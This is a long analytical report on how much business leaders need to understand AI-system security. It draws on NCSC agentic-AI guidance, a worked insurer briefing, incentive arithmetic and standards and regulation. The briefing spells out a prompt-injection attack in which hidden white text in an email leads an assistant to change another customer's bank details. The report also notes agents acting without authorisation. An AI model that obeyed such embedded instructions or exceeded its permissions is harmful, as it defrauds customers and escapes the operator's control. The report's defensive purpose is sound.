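Leaders hardly ever choose an AI system's settings. A project team picks some of them and the supplier's defaults determine the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Nobody takes such details to a chief executive, but she does decide, or at least could decide, whether an assistant acts unattended and whether the launch waits for the tests. In a summary of the agencies' guidance that New Business published, the NCSC holds people accountable for deploying an agent, for the access and safeguards they gave it, and for the consequences. The first step of the case, that leaders decide what a system can reach, is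 sound if it refers to these larger choices, and a briefing should probably stay with them too.

The "only" in the second step is about right for prompt injection, although engineers can limit an assistant without asking a leader if nobody minds the limit. They need a leader when the limit would delay the launch or remove a feature that another department wants. For many other weaknesses, the step is false. McKinsey's programmers quickly repaired the flaw in Lilli's database without anyone at the top having to give anything up. A briefing that used Lilli's unprotected field names as its main example would give a chief executive very little to decide.

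The third step is close to true by definition, but the chief executive's ignorance matters only if it makes the decision worse. If the CISO recommends tight permissions and she always takes his advice, it does no harm that she couldn't explain them. It can do harm when someone else advises the opposite. Suppose the head of customer service says that the assistant will save the work of eleven people, and the CISO says that prompt injection is a serious concern. A chief executive who cannot picture what he means can't weigh that risk against eleven salaries, so if she chooses correctly, it will be by luck.

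Even if it didn't improve outcomes, she would have another reason to understand the risk, because much of it falls on customers whose records the assistant can open and who have no say. It is hard to see how she could responsibly accept a risk on their behalf if she couldn't tell them what it was. None of this shows that leaders are ignorant of the risks, which would have to be established by surveys and inspections.

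The last step of the argument, about examples and scores, is the weakest. Risk registers often score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. An assistant that frequently sends customers the wrong form might get 4 × 3 = 12, and one that might occasionally redirect a claims payment might get 3 × 4 = 12. The scores are equal, but the two risks need entirely different remedies, and a chief executive couldn't learn from either score that withdrawing one permission would remove the second risk. She could see this if the attack were traced from start to finish, because it has to use that permission. The Copilot flaw's severity score of 9.3 had the same limitation. Customers could learn from it that the flaw was serious in general, but not how many files their own employees' assistants could open.

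That is a reason to expect examples to work better, but neither primer tests whether an official who has seen the triceratops makes different decisions from one who has seen a table of risks. Examples can also mislead. Lohn warns against concentrating on doctored inputs and neglecting other serious attacks, although his most memorable page is about a doctored input. Scores do have one clear advantage. An organisation with forty AI systems could rank them by score and choose the three or four that deserve a briefing.

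### One hour on the customer-service assistant

The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is for the people who design and operate such systems, as ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* points out, so it isn't written for boards. But Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes in detail several recommendations that require somebody senior to give up a feature, pay for something or take responsibility.

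One could turn them into a one-hour briefing for the home insurer whose new assistant answers customers' emails. The figures that follow are invented. The chief executive, the head of customer service, the finance director and the CISO meet before the launch, with someone to take notes.

**The proposal (5 minutes).** The NCSC wants organisations to first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. Some agents only make suggestions, while others act on live systems with little or no human involvement. The CISO therefore begins by explaining what the assistant will do unattended. Under the current plan, it will answer simple emails and update customers' records, including their bank details.

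The CISO spends 20 minutes demonstrating an attack. He puts an email on the screen that asks when a policy is due for renewal. White text on a white background below the signature says that the holder of a different policy has changed banks, and gives a new account number. He then follows the email through the system and asks at each point what would stop the attack.

Anyone can send it. The supplier's filter may catch it, but the insurer's testers reworded it until one version reached a test copy of the assistant. (If none did, the CISO should say so and ask the others to suppose that one eventually will.) The assistant looks up the other policy, which it can do because its login opens the whole customer database. It changes the account number and answers the question about renewal. On Friday the claims department pays a £3,000 burst-pipe claim into the attacker's account. The log shows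 an authorised assistant making a permitted change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the records look legitimate and detection takes longer.

The group spends 10 minutes estimating the worst credible loss, assuming the attacker can use every tool the assistant has and nothing else. Suppose the insurer pays 300 claims every Friday, at an average of £3,000. Someone who changed all the account numbers before one payment run could take £900,000. Taking a second run is less credible, because by then customers would be calling to ask where their money was. The finance director may add that the payment system can hold any payment whose account number changed in the past ten days. If it can, most of the £900,000 is safe whatever the assistant does, and the group should turn to the remaining risks, including that the assistant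 could send out customer files a few at a time.

**Three decisions (20 minutes).** The group first decides what the assistant may access. The NCSC counts an agent's passwords, keys and open sessions as part of its "blast radius", or how far damage can spread if something goes wrong. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, for as short a time as is practical. The insurer has to decide whether the assistant can open any customer's record, or only the record of a customer whom separate software has verified. The second option takes a few weeks to build. The NCSC also advises writing down "red lines" that an agent must never cross. "Never change bank details" would be a good one, but the NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone, so the insurer would have to remove the assistant's permission to change those details as well as put the rule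 in its instructions.

The next decision is which actions need a person's approval. The NCSC distinguishes between having people approve each action beforehand, having people watch and intervene if needed, and having no human review. Checking 400 simple requests a day at 45 seconds each would take five hours, and an employee who clicks "approve" that often will soon stop reading, so approving everything is less safe than it sounds. Watching takes less time, but an agent can act faster than anyone can follow.

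A more workable rule is to ask what the insurer could undo. It can correct a postal address if it has not yet sent anything there, but it may never recover a payment. If a dozen customers a day want to change their bank details, a member of staff could ring them all on the numbers already on file in perhaps an hour. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* similarly recommends human approval or some other robust check when an agent combines certain capabilities, including the ability to change records or send data out.

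Finally, somebody has to be able to switch the assistant off. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may involve cutting the agent's access to the network and its underlying model as well as stopping the program. In Professional Security, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx asks who will do this at 2 a.m., and thinks that person should not need a meeting first. In an earlier summary in New Business, the NCSC says the person responsible should be "empowered and incentivised" to intervene. At the insurer, the duty manager may hesitate to stop a popular product over a possible false alarm, so the head of customer service should agree in front of the others that a false alarm won't be held against the duty manager. They also need a plan for answering the mail while the assistant is off.

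The switch helps only after somebody notices a problem. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in August that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough, which is a good reason to spend more of the twenty minutes on access. An easy compromise is to run the assistant only during office hours at first. The NCSC suggests this for experiments, adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

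**The record (5 minutes).** The note-taker reads back something like this:

> We saw an email make the assistant change another customer's bank details. The worst credible loss is £900,000 in one payment run. The assistant may open only a verified customer's record and may not change bank details. Staff must approve any reply with an attachment. The duty manager can switch the assistant off at any hour without asking. The launch moves back four weeks. The head of customer service thinks the rule on bank details is too strict. We accept that a stranger may sometimes make the assistant write an absurd reply. We will meet again before the assistant gets any new permission.

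The last sentence means that if someone wants the assistant to issue refunds, the group has to reopen the decision rather than just change a setting. The note of disagreement is also useful because it shows that the others understood what they were giving up.

To encourage this kind of record, Comiter proposed that after an attack, regulators should be more lenient with organisations that had made a good-faith effort to carry out a suitability test. That would encourage leaders to hold the meeting, though some might hold it only for the paperwork.

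An hour on one email leaves out a lot, including whether the insurer should train the assistant on old correspondence and whether the supplier's website has a flaw like Lilli's. The CISO should tell the others so, or they may leave thinking they have dealt with the assistant's security. But the three decisions also limit the damage if the assistant goes wrong without an attacker, the possibility that prompted the NCSC's advice.

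### When the figures are wrong

People who brief leaders can mislead them, and leaders often can't easily check what they are told. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) offered a figure that would have looked impressive in a briefing. Its subtitle referred to a world in which 80% of ransomware attacks are "AI-driven". In such attacks, criminals typically lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors were at MIT Sloan, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

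In September 2025, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, repeated the April working paper's finding that AI had powered 80.83% of some 2,800 incidents, and assured readers that the statistic was not theoretical. Security researchers then looked at the evidence. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that none of the advisories the paper cited from the US government's cybersecurity agency mentioned AI. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics could not tell how the authors had determined that an attack involved AI, and found references to malware projects that had been inactive for years. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont, one of the main critics, dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and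 gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

The withdrawal shows that the paper had not established how often criminals use AI, not that they seldom use it. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that incident response firms still mostly find misused credentials and unpatched devices at the edge of the network. A board that believed the 80% figure might have moved money away from those problems. Even a correct figure would have given the insurer no information about its assistant, because it concerned attacks carried out with AI.

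Beaumont recommends relying on data from real incidents. A leader can also ask who produced a figure, how they did it and who paid. Asking about the method should have been enough here, because critics could find no explanation of it. Using few statistics is a better protection. If the CISO claims that an email changed a record in the test system, he can send the email again while everyone watches. The £900,000 figure is easier to get wrong, so he should show the multiplication and let the finance director correct the numbers in it. For estimating damage, Comiter suggests adversarial testing and consulting outsiders, such as academics and law enforcement.

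### When the supplier gives the briefing

An Australian regulator has criticised supplier presentations on AI, although suppliers know their products best and will usually explain them at no charge. These presentations could mislead leaders because a company that sells an assistant has reason to suggest that its filter has solved prompt injection, while one that sells protection has reason to make every threat sound new and urgent. Safe Security had the latter interest in the ransomware figure.

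A supplier can also create a false impression with accurate figures. Andrew Bolster of the security company Black Duck told Professional Security that, in the company's own research, 84% of teams want a human to check an AI agent's output before it reaches production, but only 30% have a formally governed process for AI coding tools. The first figure is about agents' output and the second is about coding tools generally, so the gap between them doesn't show that most teams are failing to do what they want. A team could have a sound process for its agents and still fall outside the 30%. Bolster may well be right that most organisations overestimate their protection, but these two figures don't prove it, and a leader with an hour to spare would be unlikely to notice that.

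One proposed safeguard is to accredit the people who test AI systems. CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry, has launched a standard with independently assessable requirements for firms that test systems built on language models. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, says that offering such tests is different from showing that one can do them well. The standard should help the insurer find competent testers, but it doesn't cover how they present their results to a board, and a competent firm still gains if the client buys more testing. CREST also says the demand came from its own members, whose clients were asking about their credentials, which is a good reason for a standard but a commercial one.

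The insurer can do more by controlling the meeting. The CISO can run it and have the supplier answer questions in writing beforehand, including what the filter missed and what access the supplier keeps. The supplier's representative can attend the attack demonstration, correct any mistakes, and leave before the decisions. The chief executive can then check whether any recommendations would earn the presenter nothing, such as removing the assistant's permission to change bank details, which requires no new product. If every recommendation is for something the presenter sells, the chief executive should get a second opinion.

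The CISO has his own interests, since a frightened chief executive may give him a larger budget. The head of customer service should therefore attend throughout, bring her own estimate of what each restriction would cost, and be free to dispute his.

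## The case that leaders know enough and lack the reason or means to act

Showing the insurer's chief executive an attack is worth an hour of her time only if it might change her decisions. Many people who work in security doubt that it would. They think leaders have heard the warnings and broadly believe them, but organisations stay insecure because safeguards cost money now, nobody in particular is responsible for the risk, or there are too few people to do the work. If they are right, leaders already know most of what a briefing would tell them.

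### Weaknesses that organisations tolerated

Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, expressed this view on 3 November 2026 in *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch*. He expects a steep rise in incidents because attackers can now use AI to find and exploit "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" on a huge scale. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, he blamed decades of "tech on the cheap". His examples were organisations that keep running obsolete systems and those that delay upgrades to save money.

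Leaders can only tolerate a weakness they know about, and Horne suggested that some do know. In a passage printed by Professional Security (2026), he warned that after businesses have gone under, leaders may have to admit that they noticed the warnings, "understood the risks" and still made the wrong choices. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, asked organisations to move "from understanding cyber risk to reducing it", as ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, agrees that there is a gap between understanding risk and reducing it. Its *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) adds that the industry can help close the gap, which also promotes its members' services.

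The NCSC's Annual Review 2026 covers the year to the end of August. In that time the agency received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). It had to support the victims in 337 cases, about 18% of the total, and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited a public-facing application, sent phishing messages, misused a valid account or exploited a remote service. Even groups linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a patch. techUK reports that the NCSC saw attackers using AI, but that this did not enable any new class of attack.

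These figures support Horne's account of ordinary security quite well. A published patch shows the knowledge was available, and someone in the organisation had probably seen the notice, though probably not the chief executive.

They support it much less well for the AI systems that organisations run, because the NCSC counted attacks on all kinds of organisations. A break-in like the one at Lilli would presumably count as an attack on a public-facing application, and a theft like the one through Drift as misuse of a valid account, so the totals do not separate out victims who lost data through an AI product. The finding about new classes of attack concerns criminals who use AI, so it does not apply to prompt injection.

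Horne's account fits some of the attacks on AI products described earlier. The flaw in Lilli's database was of a type known since the 1990s, and many companies had let employees open far too many files long before Copilot could search them. But an insurer becomes vulnerable to prompt injection when it connects a language model to its mailbox, so this isn't a weakness it has tolerated for decades. The NCSC seems to accept that AI adds exposure as well as revealing it, since ITPro's report of the review says that AI within critical infrastructure has given attackers more targets.

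### Money, staff and ownership

Security chiefs complain more often that boards don't fund their work than that boards don't believe them. At a conference in Johannesburg, Cheryl Modise of the telecoms company Telkom said that competing for funds with departments that earn revenue was one of the biggest difficulties, according to ITWeb's *CISOs urged to speak the language of business, not security* (2026). A security chief can promise only that nothing will happen if all goes well, while the insurer's head of customer service can promise to save eleven salaries.

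In *Security on a reactive budget*, Barnett thinks this explains why security budgets usually grow after an incident, an audit or a new regulation, and seldom because someone argued successfully for more money. After a breach, the organisation can put a figure on the cost of having done too little. Barnett, a director at a security consultancy, draws on experience rather than data, but Transnet, South Africa's state-owned freight company, fits the pattern. After an attack disrupted its ports in 2021, it invested in technology, training and testing, one of its security managers told the Johannesburg audience.

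Barnett writes that frightening scenarios lose their effect quickly, and that a board which approves money after a competitor's breach forgets the urgency within a quarter. That is a good reason to make decisions during a vulnerability briefing, as the insurer's executives did, and to withdraw permissions in software, where they stay withdrawn after the urgency fades.

Even organisations with money can't always get the security staff they need. More than half struggle to keep skilled security staff, according to research by ISACA, a professional association, reported in ITPro's *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* (2026). More than half of the European professionals surveyed also expected no budget increase in the coming year. Small organisations are the most constrained. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI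 while others fall behind, and the UK government has set aside £2.4 million to give small and medium-sized firms 75% off a new certificate in basic security. Such a subsidy makes sense if the owner of a small firm knows roughly what to do but can't afford it.

Divided responsibility is harder to fix with a subsidy. The head of customer service misses her target if the launch slips, while the CISO has to explain what happened if a stranger's email makes the system leak a customer's file. Only the chief executive can weigh the delay against the risk, and she may not hear about both. NCC Group's *6 takeaways from CYBERUK 2026* (2026), a security company's account of a conference, describes failures in which early warnings existed but were "fragmented, normalised or ignored", often in organisations where staff thought it futile to pass them upwards. NCC Group presents this as a problem of silence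 rather than of knowledge. That is true of the organisation, but a chief executive whose staff keep quiet doesn't know about the risk, even if her engineers do. These failures support the view that leaders know enough only where warnings reached the chief executive and she ignored them.

### Why a well-informed executive might launch anyway

According to the argument from incentives, leaders may leave a weakness unfixed even when everyone is careful and speaks up. Suppose the insurer can launch its email assistant on Monday, or wait four weeks for software that limits the assistant to the record of a verified customer. The assistant will replace the work of eleven people who cost £40,000 a year each, so the delay would cost about £34,000, and the software costs another £26,000. Waiting is therefore certain to cost the insurer £60,000, all of it in the current quarter.

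Now suppose that without the software there is a 10% chance that somebody will use an email to extract a batch of claims files within two years. The breach would do £1 million of damage. The insurer would bear £400,000 of that in investigators, lawyers and lost business, and its customers would bear £600,000 in fraud and wasted time. (All these figures are invented.)

If everyone's losses count, the expected damage is 10% of £1 million, or £100,000. That is more than the £60,000 cost of waiting, so the insurer should wait. But the insurer's own expected loss is only £40,000, so waiting costs it more than it saves. The chief executive may have even less reason to wait, because her bonus depends on this year's results and she may have left before anything goes wrong. If she gives a later loss half the weight of a loss this quarter, she is comparing an expected loss of £20,000 with the £60,000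 cost of waiting.

In general, she launches whenever *p × s × w × L < C*. Here *p* is the chance of a breach that waiting would prevent, *L* is the total damage, *s* is the share that falls on the insurer, *w* is the weight she gives to later losses, and *C* is the cost of waiting. She would wait if *p* were above *C / (s × w × L)*.

| Losses that count | Damage counted | She waits if the chance of a breach is above |
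|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | £1,000,000 | 6% |
| The insurer's | £400,000 | 15% |
| The insurer's, at half weight | £200,000 | 30% |

When the risk is between 6% and 30%, a chief executive who knows every number exactly will launch, although waiting would be better for everyone taken together. A briefing that correctly raised her estimate of the risk from 2% to 10% would not change the launch date.

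British officials have made this argument about software in general for years. The UK government's *2022 cyber security incentives and regulation review* (2022) concluded that the government could not leave security solely to the market. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, told a conference two years later that companies know how to build secure technology but that "value and cost" still drive what they sell and buy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO* (2024). The government now plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

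Liability would raise *s*, but perhaps not enough to change the decision. If the insurer had to compensate its customers in full, the chief executive would weigh £50,000 against the £60,000 and still launch. She would wait only if she also expected to answer personally for a breach two years later, or if the chance of a breach were above 12%.

The example understates the value of briefings because it gives her only two options. Perhaps the assistant rarely needs the claims files, and staff could check them for the few customers who ask, at a cost of £15,000. If removing the assistant's access prevents the same breach, she gains £20,000 for that £15,000, and she will remove it without any change in the law or her bonus. But she has to know that the option exists, and a demonstration could show her. Poor incentives are a much stronger objection to briefings when every useful safeguard is expensive.

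### A bank's letter to its suppliers

Suppliers also have incentives to neglect security, according to one large customer. In April 2025, Patrick Opet, the CISO of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. He wrote that fierce competition leads software companies to put new features ahead of security and to rush out products without adequate protection. Over three years, several of the bank's suppliers had suffered security incidents, and the bank had cut some of them off from its systems.

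Opet was most worried about how online services connect to their customers. Companies used to keep outward-facing systems, such as websites, apart from internal ones. Now an outside service often connects directly to internal data with an access token. His example was an AI tool that organises calendars and has "read only" access to company email. The tool can save a lot of time, but that access is enough to let anyone who compromises it read confidential messages.

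Four months after the letter, thieves used the tokens that customers had given to Drift in much this way. By then, security chiefs had a clear public warning about such connections. One commentator wrote in the SC Media column *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve* that the letter expressed a frustration many of them already felt. The letter is weaker evidence of what the people who approve purchases knew, because a head of sales who wanted a chatbot for the company website had probably never heard of Opet.

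Opet asked other customers to reject these connections until suppliers offer something better. A large bank may be able to insist. If the home insurer refuses, it loses the product, and the supplier barely notices. Several hundred customers could force a change by refusing together, but those who hadn't refused would benefit too, so each has a reason to wait for others to do it. Opet says customers often have little choice because much software now comes only as an online service. An insurer may therefore understand the danger and still sign the contract.

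### Knowing about a risk and knowing its size

The chief executive in the worked example knew the chance of a breach and what it would cost. Real executives seldom have either number, which is the main weakness in the claim that they know enough. A board that records that it "accepts the security risks of AI" has not decided anything if it has no idea whether it has accepted a loss of £10,000 or £10 million.

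Several people who stress incentives also say that organisations lack information. Waller (2024), an NCSC official, listed "unquantified risk" in his slides on software security directly above the costs that consumers and society bear. PQShield's *NCSC* (2025), a security company's summary of an NCSC blog post, includes the point that buyers in complex supply chains don't know enough about how secure products are. Horne has also made both points. In his first major speech as head of the NCSC, in 2024, he called the risk to the country "widely underestimated", according to NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn*. In April 2026 he planned to tell organisations that neglected their technology that they were "failing to grasp the reality of today's world", according to Board Agenda's *UK cybersecurity chief warns of perfect storm* (2026). Both remarks describe a failure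 to understand the risk rather than a decision to accept it.

ISACA's chief strategist, Chris Dimitriadis, says that boards recognise the importance of security in general but fail to fund it. On AI he says, "You can't really protect what you don't understand". The distinction is sensible, because a chief executive can draw on decades of breaches to judge what an unpatched server might cost, but has far less evidence for judging the risk of an assistant that reads emails from strangers. Any estimate of that risk will also go out of date quickly, because progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", as the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

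Nobody can tell her the chance of a successful prompt injection with much confidence, and if it might be anything from 3% to 30%, she can't use the table above to decide when to launch. She can judge the possible damage much more easily, because her staff can list in an afternoon what the assistant can open, change and send. A leader who has never seen that list may sincerely say she knows AI is risky and has accepted the risk.

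Barnett distinguishes gaps that "a board has consciously chosen to accept" from gaps that nobody noticed. Signed memos can help to tell which is which. If the CISO wrote "prompt injection: high" and the chief executive signed the memo, the chief executive had been warned but may not have understood the risk. If the CISO wrote that a single email could release 40,000 claims files and the chief executive signed anyway, the launch date or her bonus is a more likely explanation than ignorance, and showing her the attack again would probably not help.

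## The case that security should not depend on what leaders understand

It may be a mistake to make security depend on chief executives' judgment if many of them will never be well informed and those who are would sometimes launch an insecure system anyway. The home insurer's chief executive can't tell whether the wiring in her office is safe, and nobody thinks she should learn. She relies on manufacturers to sell safe equipment and on an electrician to install it properly. Some people want buyers of AI systems to have similar protection. Suppliers would build secure products and pay for the damage when they didn't, and independent testers would check their work against a published standard.

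### Moving the work to suppliers

Ten government agencies, including the NCSC, took this view of software in general in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They objected that manufacturers relied on fixing flaws in products already in use and left customers to apply the patches at their own expense, according to Mondaq's *The US Government Is Working Globally To Shift Cyber Duties*. Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, wanted the industry to accept that the burden of safety should never fall solely on the customer, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

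The guidance is for manufacturers. Carahsoft's *Guidance Secure by Design Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk Overview*, a reseller's summary, explains its two main terms. A product is "secure by design" if its makers built it to give reasonable protection against intruders, and "secure by default" if it resists common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge. For instance, CISA thinks customers should not have to pay more for logging or for a second proof of identity at login. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also organise their own leadership around these goals, so a leader still has to understand security, but at the supplier rather than the customer.

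The economic argument for this is strong. Suppose 2,000 companies buy the insurer's email assistant and each spends £10,000 on testing it. That is £20 million spent looking for the same flaws, mostly without access to the code. The supplier could spend £500,000 on better tests and repair whatever it found for everyone. (These figures are invented.) Microsoft, for example, repaired the Copilot flaw on its own servers, which no customer could have done.

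The argument is weaker for anything that differs between customers, such as the records an assistant can open. The guidance is also voluntary. More than 200 manufacturers have signed a related pledge, according to CISA, but the insurer can't tell from a signature whether a particular product is secure.

### Standards for AI systems and for the people who test them

The UK's voluntary code applies the same approach to AI, though it gives the buyer more to do. Each provision is either a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"). Developers must test every system before release and record where they obtained public training data. They should also share their test results with operators and log changes to a system's standing instructions. Operators must test the system, limit its permissions, and reassess the risks whenever somebody adds or changes a setting. The insurer in the earlier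 example skipped this reassessment when, three months after launch, it let its assistant issue refunds.

The code still relies on some understanding. Its first principle is to raise awareness, and organisations must require all staff to keep up with threats to AI systems. That presumably includes the chief executive, but the government sets out the particular duties of senior leaders in a separate code on cyber governance.

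ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has the same 13 principles in almost the same words. It draws on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the European standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. The insurer could therefore write the standard into its contract and ask for an assessor's report, which would be more useful than the supplier's answers to a questionnaire.

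The insurer also needs a way to judge the testers, and CREST launched an accreditation for this purpose in August 2026. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), CREST examines a firm's staff, methods and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The firm must also hold CREST's ordinary accreditation for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, or apply for both together. Testing must cover the whole system, including its data sources, its tools and any other software that its output affects. That scope is sensible because a tester who examined only the language model inside Lilli would have missed the flaw in its database.

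A buyer could easily ask for the wrong certificate. A month earlier CREST had opened a different accreditation, for firms that use AI in their own penetration tests, as Simpson (2026) explained on its website. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive it. This accreditation recognises responsible use of AI, but a firm could meet that standard and still know little about attacking an AI assistant. Singapore planned to introduce, by the third quarter of 2026, its own accreditation for firms that test AI systems, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The person who hires the tester, rather than the chief executive, needs to know how these schemes differ.

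### What regulators expect directors to know

American and European rule-makers disagree about how much directors need to know about cybersecurity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that listed companies disclose whether any of their directors had cybersecurity expertise, but it would not have required them to appoint an expert. The SEC dropped the proposal in 2023 and gave its reasons in *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure*, published in the Federal Register that year.

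Supporters had argued that investors needed the information to judge a company and to vote on its directors. Opponents replied that directors routinely oversee risks in which they have no technical training. They also feared that disclosure would pressure companies into appointing experts when there were too few available, and one warned that companies might pay for these appointments by spending less on their defences. Some thought that hackers might target directors named as experts.

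The SEC mostly agreed with the opponents. It concluded that managers mostly design and run security, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee them effectively, "as they do with other sophisticated technical matters". It added that directors' expertise might not be material to investors in every company. Companies still have to describe how the board oversees security risks and what relevant expertise their managers have. In an SEC statement, one commissioner called disclosing managers' expertise an important first step.

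This supports the view that the CISO, rather than the board, should have the knowledge. The support is limited because the SEC was deciding what investors need to know and did not measure whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer breaches. The comparison with other technical matters may also fit AI poorly. A director with no accounting qualification can use audited accounts, which are prepared under rules developed over decades. No one can yet give her equally dependable information about the security of an AI assistant that reads email from strangers.

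Under Article 20 of the NIS2 directive (European Union, 2022), which covers organisations providing important services, members of management bodies must take training so that they can identify risks and assess how their organisation manages them. The management bodies must also approve and oversee the organisation's security measures, and they can be liable if it breaks the rules. NCSC Ireland welcomes these requirements in *Cyber Governance Management Boards* because it thinks accountability belongs at the highest executive level.

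The duty to train is loosely worded. The original draft, reproduced in *NIS 2 Directive, Proposal 16.12.2020*, would have required managers to take "specific trainings, on a regular basis". The adopted text drops "specific" and seems to attach "on a regular basis" only to the training that organisations are encouraged to offer other employees. Read literally, it would let a director comply by taking one general course. Member states have to put the directive into national law, so some may require more. The directive also leaves national rules on the liability of public servants and elected officials unchanged, so a minister may face no personal liability under it. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), shows the amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

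DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is stricter. It is in force for banks, insurers and other financial firms, and it applies directly, without national laws to carry it out. Under Article 5(4), members of the management body must "actively keep up to date" with enough knowledge to understand and assess technology risk. They must also regularly take specific training "commensurate to the ICT [information and communication technology] risk being managed", according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*. And they must approve and periodically review the policy on outside suppliers, according to Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top*. If the home insurer were in the EU, its directors would probably need more training before letting an assistant change bank details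 than before letting one sort internal documents.

Expectations for banks go further still. The European Central Bank wants each bank to have at least one non-executive director with recent practical experience of technology and security risks, and suggests five years is enough, according to Skadden's *ECB Mandates Board Expertise in Addressing ICT and Security Risks* (2024). It also expects training at least once a year.

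Neither Article 20 nor Article 5(4) mentions AI. A director could take a good course on passwords, ransomware and backups, comply with both, and never hear of prompt injection.

European lawmakers rely on more than educated directors. NIS2 also makes organisations consider the specific weaknesses of each direct supplier, and Article 24 lets member states require them to use products certified under European schemes. Such a requirement would protect organisations even if their directors had learned nothing from their training.

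### A well-tested product meets the insurer's mail

The insurer is much safer than most buyers are today if an assessor has confirmed that the email assistant's supplier meets the ETSI standard and a firm with the right CREST accreditation has tested the product. But some of the weaknesses return when the insurer connects the assistant to its own mail and records.

| Weakness | What the supplier can do before the sale | What can return at the insurer |
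|---|---|---|
| A database flaw like the one in Lilli | Find it and repair it for every customer | Little, unless the insurer adds software with flaws of its own |
| A forgotten test account | Delete it | Accounts that the insurer's own staff create and forget |
| Poisoned training data | Record where the data came from and limit who can add to it | The whole risk, if the supplier retrains the assistant on the insurer's old mail |
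| A stolen access token | Store tokens safely and make them expire quickly | A thief can still reach whatever the insurer let the token open |
| Prompt injection | Make each attempt less likely to succeed | Any stranger can email the assistant, which may then use all its permissions |

The first two rows strongly support relying on suppliers. A chief executive could hardly have found either flaw, and a competent supplier can remove both without her help.

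Prompt injection is different because the supplier cannot remove it. The ETSI standard requires developers to report such threats to operators, so a supplier can comply by sending the insurer an accurate letter about prompt injection. The insurer then has to work out what an attacker could do with its mailbox and customer database, which the supplier may never have seen. Both the code and the standard warn that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls.

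The rule on permissions leaves a similar gap. An assistant may have only the permissions "required for functionality", and someone must assess the risk of each. But if the head of customer service decides that the assistant's job includes changing bank details, it needs permission to change them. The standard can't determine whether the assistant should have that job. It also lets operators choose their controls according to cost and "corporate risk tolerance", which the board sets at the insurer.

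The test report isn't enough either, because the testers probably attacked the supplier's demonstration system, with made-up customers in its database and perhaps fewer permissions than the insurer plans to grant. The insurer needs a second test after connecting the system to its own, and another before it lets the system issue refunds.

If suppliers were liable for security failures, courts would have to decide whether the supplier or the customer was at fault. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant changed an account number because of an instruction in an email. The insurer would blame the model for obeying a stranger, and the supplier would blame the insurer for letting the assistant change account numbers. The law could make suppliers pay for losses under the original settings and customers pay for losses caused by loosening them. That would encourage suppliers to choose cautious settings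 and customers to think before changing them. But a supplier could abuse the rule by delivering an assistant so restricted that every customer had to loosen its settings immediately and take on the liability.

### Who chooses the connections

Somebody at the insurer must therefore decide what the assistant can access. Critics of this view conclude that the insurer's leaders need to understand the weaknesses, but supporters can answer that the leaders don't have to make that decision themselves.

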